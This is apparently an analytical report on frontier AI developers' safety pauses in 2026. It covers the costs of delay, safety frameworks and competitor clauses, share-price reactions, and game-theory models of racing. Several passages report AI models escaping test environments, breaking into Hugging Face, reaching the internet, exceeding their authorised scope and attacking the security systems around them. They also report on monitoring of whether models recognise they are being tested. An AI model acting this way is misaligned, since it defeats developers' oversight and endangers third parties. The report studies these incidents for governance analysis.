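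#### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus in October.

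Some outsiders are better placed to check. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to what an employee has. They might be able to see whether a large run had begun or whether researchers were using a new model too early. But they would still need to be assigned to check the dates and allowed to publish what they found. Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't assign anyone to check the 14 days.

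### What rivals released in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents by the firm Artificial Analysis. The first model came out in the month when OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and the last in the month when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining.

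Google's releases show that the frontier as a whole kept advancing while one or two companies paused. Their dates are not evidence that Google was taking advantage of its rivals' delays. Preparing four models takes time, and Google had probably planned at least the first before OpenAI shelved its own in late September.

Google's record also gives reason to doubt that incidents alone explain which companies paused. CyberScoop reported that Google's models were among those that escaped from internal test environments during the summer, but Google is not known to have announced a pause in response. It may have postponed work without announcing it, or its incidents may have been less serious. Outsiders cannot tell from the release dates which explanation is right.

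A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published a statement proposing a limit on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligent system could become. The statement included no numerical threshold or timetable, so it gave Anthropic no assurance that OpenAI would also delay its next training run.

### Responses to incidents and proactive delays

| Developer and case | What stopped | What continued | Reason given | Length |
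|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | General release | Staff and partner use; sales of other models | Cyber risk | February to June |
| OpenAI: August RL pause | RL that prepares the latest models for release | Sales of existing models | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest RL run | The start of the run | Sales of existing models | Need for evidence of alignment and safeguards | Until 28 August |
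| Anthropic: summer pause | Higher-risk RL environments; external cyber evaluations | Other training; sales of existing models | Unauthorised actions in tests | Several weeks for the environments |
| Meta: Muse | Release of one model | Sales of existing models | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| OpenAI: September pause | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Security testing; sales of existing models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
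| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | No new date known |
| Anthropic: next model | Pretraining | Smaller research; safety work | Higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic: new frontier models | General release | Sales of existing models | Misuse classifiers below standard | Until they improve |
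| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Use of each new model in capability research | Safety and security work | Time to study the model | 14 days per model |

The pauses that followed incidents affected many people's work at once but ended within weeks. In September, for example, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models for 11 days. The delays that Anthropic described as precautions lasted longer but disrupted less work. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months while its staff used the model, and it postponed a pretraining run while smaller experiments continued.

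The rule for waiting another week suggests two reasons for the difference. First, a company that stops all its most advanced training loses more each week (a higher K) than one that postpones a single launch. Second, an incident reveals specific faults, so the first week of repairs can remove a lot of risk (a large p₀ − p₁). Once the company has fixed the faults it can find, another week is worth much less. A precautionary delay has no such natural end, so the developer has to choose the standard for ending it.

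Part of the difference may come from which pauses and delays become public. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim and the press have reasons to ask what happened next, so even a short pause tends to become known. Short precautionary delays are easier to miss, so the precautionary delays on record may be longer than most.

The two groups also overlap. Anthropic said that no incident prompted the November delay, and that may be true of the immediate decision. But its models had taken unauthorised actions a few months earlier, which gave its leaders good reason to want a higher standard. GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither group because OpenAI acted on a bad test result before the public could use the model.

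### Which delays reached customers

Few of the training delays had an obvious effect on what customers could buy that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after it disclosed that it had paused some training. It launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month when pretraining of the next model was due to begin. New models kept arriving. Tech Trenches concludes that they arrived on schedule, but that conclusion is less safe because outsiders don't know the company's internal schedule.

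This is expected, because a model on sale in November finished pretraining some time before. Release delays affect customers first. People could have used Mythos, Muse and GPT-6.1 Astra sooner if they had not been delayed, and Anthropic's hold on general release may have the same effect in the coming months.

Customers would notice the pretraining delay only when the next Claude model was due, probably well into 2027. The launch could be less than six weeks late, because Anthropic could recover some of the time through better training methods or more chips. But it could also recover time by shortening the safety tests at the end.

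## The developer's stated limits on risk

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Following it can delay a model, because the developer has to finish the required safeguards before going further. To estimate the delay, an outsider needs to know what the developer measures, which stages the rules cover, who decides and what exceptions the policy allows.

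### How a framework can hold up a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, which can delay its launch. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further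 development" until it has specified them.

OpenAI begins with automated tests, for which it sets indicative scores in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. The final rating is a judgement based on all the evidence, so an outsider can't predict it from test scores alone. When a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI also begins work on safeguards before any formal rating. If the safeguards are ready in time, the rating may cause no delay.

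OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them, although the board can reverse the leadership's decisions. The leadership's record therefore matters more to a forecaster than the group's.

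The people who measure the risks matter too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and other rules. The framework can require a delay only for risks it covers, so it would not require OpenAI to hold back an extremely persuasive model, though OpenAI could still choose to. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that society could not cope with such a model even if it had prepared for one.

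### Five developers' policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the common features of developers' policies, but stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk. The table summarises five policies. The entries for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and xAI describe policies published in 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

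| Developer and version | What triggers the rule | What has to wait | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: release, and in cybersecurity large-scale internal use. Critical: further development | Can lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to commit serious sabotage or to automate research | No general pledge to halt; Anthropic publishes plans and risk reports | Follows its industry-wide recommendations if confident that rivals do |
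| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | General release, until a company body approves the safety argument | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Meta, 2025 | Ability to help bring about a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | High risk: release. Critical risk: development | Critical only if the model would *uniquely* enable the attack |
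| xAI, 2025 | How often the model answers dangerous requests, or lies, in tests | Release | Expected benefits may outweigh a bad test result |

xAI's policy differs from the others because its tests measure how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. A developer can pass such a test by improving the model's refusals, without making it any less capable. That is usually quicker than building a new security system, so this kind of rule will probably cause shorter delays.

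### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards or withdraw a pause because of what rivals do. OpenAI's clause applies if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

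Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards that the company expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic commits to the second set only where "we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". OpenAI therefore has to keep its safeguards when nobody can tell how careful a rival is being, whereas Anthropic does not have to meet its own recommendations.

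The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint may not lower the total risk. Anthropic fears that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is strongest for misuse, because a criminal needs only one capable model, and blocking access to a second achieves little if the first is freely available.

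The argument for relaxing safeguards because a rival lacks them is much weaker for models that cause damage by themselves. An agent that escapes from OpenAI's computers is an additional danger, however many have already escaped from a rival's. A developer that relaxed its internal controls because a rival had none would therefore add to the total risk.

The main argument against the clauses is that each developer can cite the others to justify relaxing its own safeguards. Under OpenAI's rule, OpenAI can lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, then lower them again if that company relaxes further. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each step may add too little risk to count as a meaningful increase.

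Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. The advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce a formal reduction in its safeguards, but a rival's release could change the outcome of an ordinary judgement without an announcement.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

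Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, also describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, says that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advance faster than the safeguards.

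Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The old policy required a pause if a safeguard was missing, but Anthropic can now go ahead if it thinks the benefits are large enough. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, and publicly grades its own progress. It calls these goals ambitious but "not hard commitments". It also publishes Risk Reports, which explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It aims to have outside experts review these reports.

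Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because it could not make the world safe by holding back alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance.

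A company pledges in advance to pause because it expects to be tempted not to later. Such a pledge matters most when rivals are close and pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as those conditions were arriving. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on with weak safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge until then. But if the company expected to break the pledge under pressure, keeping it would have misled anyone who relied on it.

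The new policy took effect the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. The timing isn't evidence that Mythos would have breached the old policy, though it looks convenient. A rewrite of this size probably took months, and Anthropic later withheld Mythos from the public for longer than its framework required. In November, it also postponed pretraining without making the delay depend on its rivals. Anthropic's leaders evidently still pause when they choose to, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires them to.

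Anthropic has also revised the policy often. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was the fourth update in less than five months. A forecast that relies on a particular clause should allow for the chance that Anthropic changes it before the model is ready.

### GPT-6 Astra crosses a threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

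On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but let other work with it continue. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

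By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also taken full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are the company's own results. A persistent attacker could still sometimes succeed against a model that refuses 91.5% of requests, so OpenAI also relied on monitoring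 and account checks.

The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only testers could use the most advanced cyber functions, and ordinary users got a model with stricter filters. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these filters might stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running ones.

Crossing the threshold therefore changed the form of the release more than its date. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards but sets no minimum wait, and it calls for the advisory group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Restricting a few functions fits both requirements. In terms of the rule for waiting another week, the restriction removes much of the risk that more testing would have removed (p₀ − p₁), and OpenAI avoids most of the cost of delay (K) because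 most customers want Astra for other work. OpenAI could restrict these functions because it hosts the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on blocking a function, because users can remove the block.

The case also shows how much freedom OpenAI has to interpret its own rules. The 2025 framework gave examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds. It had strengthened its safeguards for Astra and then decided itself that they were enough. That judgement may have been sound, but OpenAI had not previously published a standard for Critical safeguards that outsiders could use to check it.

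OpenAI may release its next Critical model with less delay because it can reuse many of the safeguards it built for Astra. Most of the delay is therefore likely to come with the first model to reach a new level.

### OpenAI's revisions after the summer

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs, but the agents were running an evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

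On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. It had already begun to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

More detailed guidelines followed on 29 September. OpenAI recommended setting limits on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and blocking training if the model exceeds them. It also wanted to develop safety cases, structured and evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* noted that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

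OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a broader process. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. OpenAI also believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Some of that delay will now come before staff can use a model, when outsiders are less likely to notice it.

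### Inferring tolerance from conduct

Developers state only part of their risk tolerance, even in detailed frameworks. OpenAI defines how severe a harm must be, but requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without saying what probability of harm is acceptable. Anthropic promises to explain how it weighs risks against benefits, but doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. Outsiders have to infer the rest from what the companies do.

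The rule for waiting another week makes this possible, within limits. A developer waits while (p₀ − p₁) × L + Q is greater than K. Here L is the loss from an accident as the developer itself weighs it, including any concern for victims it would never have to compensate. A developer with a low risk tolerance has a high L. The developer is indifferent between waiting and releasing when L equals

B = (K − Q) / (p₀ − p₁)

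If the developer releases the model, L is at most B, and if it waits, L is at least B. A single decision therefore gives only an upper or a lower bound on L.

Suppose another week of testing would cut the chance of an accident by half a percentage point without improving the product. If the week would cost $200 million, a developer that releases now values avoiding the accident at no more than $40 billion ($200 million divided by 0.005). If the week would cost $50 million, that limit falls to $10 billion, and the release is much stronger evidence of a high risk tolerance. If the week would cost $1 billion, the limit is $200 billion, and even a very cautious company might have released the model.

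When a developer delays a model and then releases it, the two decisions set a lower and an upper limit on how much it values avoiding an accident. A developer that waits through the week described above, at a cost of $200 million, values avoiding the accident at $40 billion or more. If the next week of testing would cost the same but cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the developer releases instead, it values avoiding the accident at $200 billion or less. The range is wide even though every number in the example is exact.

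Real cases are less exact, partly because a developer acts on its own estimate of the probabilities. A cautious company that is too confident in its tests will behave like a reckless one that understands the danger. A restricted release is also harder to interpret. OpenAI's decision to release Astra with limited cyber functions does not show whether it would have accepted the risk of releasing the full model.

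A developer can also act more cautiously than its written policy requires. Anthropic restricted Mythos even though its framework did not require it to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authorised scope in tests, not because it had crossed a new capability threshold. A forecaster who looked only at the thresholds would have missed both delays. But the forecaster also needs to estimate how much the developer gave up before treating either delay as evidence of low risk tolerance, and OpenAI may have given up little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

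## What a delay costs the developer

Under the rule for waiting another week, the developer weighs the risk removed against K, the profit and market position it loses in that week. K has several parts, which depend on what the developer has stopped. A developer that delays a launch loses sales immediately, whereas one that postpones a training run loses almost none until the finished model would have launched, perhaps a year later.

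### The cost at each stage

A developer that holds back a finished model can't charge for it and may lose some customers to a rival with a better one. The loss is smaller if the developer already sells a strong model, because most customers keep paying for that one and the developer loses only the extra revenue the new model would have earned. Before Anthropic listed its shares, its existing investors expected a slower rollout to leave near-term earnings intact because demand for its current models was strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. These investors were about to benefit from a high share price, so they had reason to sound confident.

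An older model protects a developer's business less as rivals improve. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site. In his review of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on customers' dislike of three recent Claude models and partly on the strength of GPT-6 Astra. Astra launched on 3 September, so it can explain slower growth only in the last weeks of the quarter. The disappointing models are the likelier cause, which suggests that releasing a weak model on time can also slow a developer's growth.

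Computing capacity costs money whether or not a developer uses it. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the contracts. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion of this "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, the $450 billion is $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a week, although the payments probably start lower and rise as new data centres open.

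But a company that is short of chips can postpone a training run and use the reserved capacity to serve customers or run smaller experiments. A shortage therefore lowers the cost of postponing training, as long as the company can move other work onto those chips. Anthropic was evidently short of chips in the third quarter, judging by the $5.0 billion it spent on extra computing power at short notice.

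Suspending internal use mainly slows research, because staff now use AI models to build the next ones. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The figure measures how much the researchers use the agents rather than how much they achieve with them, so the amount of research lost in a week's suspension is probably growing more slowly.

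Staff who work on safety can't build models at the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. But a delay can also help a company keep and attract people. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice they had heard about.

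| Kind of delay | Main costs | When they fall |
|---|---|---|
| Training postponed | Later launch of the next model; unused chips if no other work fills them | Mostly when the model would have launched |
| Internal use suspended | Slower research | At once |
| Access limited | Sales to customers without access | At once |
| Release postponed | Extra revenue from the new model; customers who switch | At once |
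| Release cancelled | The same, plus any training work a successor can't reuse | At once, until a successor launches |

Whether a company can bear these costs depends on its cash. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81 billion by listing its shares in November. A developer that needed a new model to attract its next investors would find the same delay much harder to afford.

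### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

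A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest score for seven weeks, from 5 March 2026 until 23 April, when OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it. Losing first place also matters less to customers who use a model for one purpose. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable still led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

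The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises 1.6 points in six weeks, almost as much as Astra's lead over Fable. A six-week delay can therefore decide which company is first, but it would not leave a leading developer far behind.

These figures are consistent with Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are only a few months apart. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A six-week delay is about a fifth of the average lead over Chinese models and a third of the lead over open-weight ones. It could be as long as a company's whole lead over another US company.

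Release dates can understate the US lead over China because US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the measured US lead, although that figure is the author's own estimate.

Delaying a release also gives followers less to copy. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of US ones, which is called distillation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that the leading US developers' advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. If a US company holds back a model, Chinese developers have to wait longer to learn from it, so the company may keep much of its real lead over them. The delay protects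 it less against other US developers, which depend less on copying. Postponing training hurts the company more than postponing release, because its own progress slows while rivals can keep learning from existing models.

### What six weeks could cost Anthropic

Anthropic reportedly made $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Its prospectus later gave an unaudited figure of $16.96 billion, which barely changes the result. If a new model would raise revenue by 20%, Anthropic would forgo about $260 million for each week of delay, or about $1.6 billion over six weeks, not counting any loss of customers.

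The 20% is an assumption, and the estimated cost changes in proportion to it. The cost also depends on how large the company is when the delayed model would have launched. According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), the brokerage GF Securities estimated that Anthropic's revenue would reach an annual rate of about $89 billion, or $1.7 billion a week, in December.

| Revenue added by the new model (assumed) | Six weeks at the third-quarter rate | Six weeks at the estimated December rate |
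|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 40% | $3.1 billion | $4.1 billion |

Even the December rate may be too low for estimating the loss from the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November, because the postponed model would probably not have launched until well into 2027. If revenue had doubled by then, the loss would double too.

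The profit lost is smaller than the revenue lost, because serving customers takes computing power. If half of each extra dollar went on such costs, the $1.6 billion in lost revenue would mean $0.8 billion in lost profit, or about $130 million a week. If the delay also drove away customers who bring in 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and they stayed away for a year, the company would lose another $1.3 billion in sales, nearly as much as it lost from the late launch itself.

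The weekly figure also helps show how much risk Anthropic tolerates. If Anthropic skipped a week of testing to save $130 million, and that week would have cut the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point, it would be valuing avoiding that accident at no more than $26 billion.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, from a previous close of $91.88 to $106.45. Its market value rose by about $190 billion to nearly $1.42 trillion. Nolan reported a jump of roughly 7% when the market opened, but the opening price of $96.71 was only about 5% above the previous close, so the 7% probably describes the first minutes of trading.

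Investors had several other reasons to buy that day. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that track those indexes would have to buy its shares, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. There were also rumours of strong November sales and an imminent announcement about encryption. The shares were already recovering from a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus.

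Nobody can simply subtract the effect of joining an index, either. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's shares had also been volatile without any news of a delay. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* reports that they opened at $111.50 on their first day, 19 November, and fell below the $83 offer price within a week.

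Tech Trenches concludes only that the market did not treat the six-week delay as a cost, but even that is hard to establish from one day's trading. A loss of $1.6 billion is about a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's market value, far too small to detect on a day when the price moved by 16%. Investors could have expected the whole loss and still bought the shares for other reasons.

Prediction markets offer a small sign of how investors react to weak sales. Mowshowitz reports that markets on Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue became known. He thinks the fall was small because traders already knew Anthropic's models had been doing badly against rivals.

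A better test would take many announced delays and compare each developer's share price with those of similar companies on the same day. Few suitable cases exist so far. OpenAI is still private, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses, so the effect of one delayed model on their share prices is hard to detect.

### Did the delays cost Anthropic and OpenAI their leads?

Amodei's claim that holding back Mythos probably used up much of a several-month lead can be partly tested. At the end of February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, the best public models scored about 156 on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, scored 161. At the usual pace, rivals would have needed about four months to close that gap, but OpenAI closed it in two. Its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on 23 April, almost seven weeks before Fable came out.

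If Mythos was already as capable in February as Fable was in June, Anthropic lost about eight weeks in first place by delaying. That supports Amodei's claim, although "several-month" may overstate the lead. But the February model may have been weaker than Fable, and the margins of error on the June and April scores overlap almost completely. The lead in hacking may have lasted longer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic did not report until October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

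The delay did less visible damage to sales. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, although most customers could not use a Mythos-class model until the last three weeks of the second quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributed the growth to demand for Claude's coding abilities and, more recently, to Mythos itself. Restricting the model may even have helped advertise it. Revenue might still have grown faster with a general release, but only if Anthropic had enough chips to serve the extra customers. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was a cover for a shortage of computing power. If there was a shortage, Anthropic lost fewer sales by waiting than its lead would suggest.

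The evidence differs between OpenAI's two delays. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales by releasing GPT-6 Astra late, but it kept its position. The model went straight to the top of Epoch's index, and it attracted about 13% of companies' AI spending, compared with 8% for Claude Fable, according to data from the payments company Ramp.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more. Mowshowitz, writing after the planned October launch date, considered Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. That is one reviewer's judgement, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have beaten Opus 5.5. If so, OpenAI gave up first place for at least several weeks.

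## Whether rivals push a release forward

How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends partly on what its rivals do in the meantime. Rivals make the same calculation, so each developer's best release date depends on the dates it expects the others to choose. Economists use game theory to study such choices and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. In most of their models, competition shortens safety work, but a rival can also give a developer a reason to wait.

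### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus caution wins, and only the winner's caution affects the risk. If the winner's caution is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

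Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader would like to be completely cautious, but caution makes it easier to overtake. If the leader's caution is s and its lead in capability is Δ, the second team can win only by cutting its own caution below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the most caution the leader can afford is

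s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete hostility, the leader's caution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40%. This agrees with most of the past cases, in which developers took longer when no rival was close.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams whose capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The probability is averaged over all the leads that could result.

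| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities all raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to win, and a leader that knows a rival is just behind has to be less cautious. Teams without this information all choose the same level of caution.

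Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With capabilities spread between 0 and 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

### Being first to release

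Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include release dates. In a preemption game, each firm chooses when to release and may release early to gain the advantage of being first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, the unreviewed preprint mentioned earlier, applies this kind of game to two AI developers.

The two firms start work at the same time. Their models improve with development, but more and more slowly, and better models do less harm to others. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market, and both firms discount future profits at 10% per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary, so only the order of the release dates and their relative distance matter.

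1. A firm without a rival waits until its model's value is growing by no more than 10% per unit of time. In the example, this happens at date 2.40.
2. If two firms both planned to release at 2.40, each would get half the market. By releasing a moment earlier, either could get 70% with a model that was almost as good, so neither can count on the other to wait.
3. Each firm therefore plans to release a little before the other, until going first is worth no more than going second. A firm that goes second can wait until 2.40 and take the remaining 30%. The two options are equally good when the first firm releases at 0.38, because 70% of the model's discounted value at that date (0.307) equals 30% of its value at 2.40 (0.715).
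4. The best date for society is 2.64. This is slightly later than a single firm would choose, because the firm ignores the harm to others.

In this example, fear of the rival accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64. Making the firms pay for all the harm they cause would delay the first release only to 0.78, while cutting the first firm's market share from 70% to half would delay it to 2.40. Cutting that share to 60% would delay the release only to 0.72.

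Two of the preprint's other claims do not follow from its equations. The first is that both firms release at 0.38. If one firm releases then, the other would earn 0.15 by releasing at the same time and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so one early release and one late one is the more likely outcome. The second is that a compulsory waiting period would make models worse because firms would declare them finished sooner. In the equations, the waiting period reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same proportion, so it gives firms no reason to change when they declare a model finished. Neither error affects the argument that fear of being second brings the first release forward.

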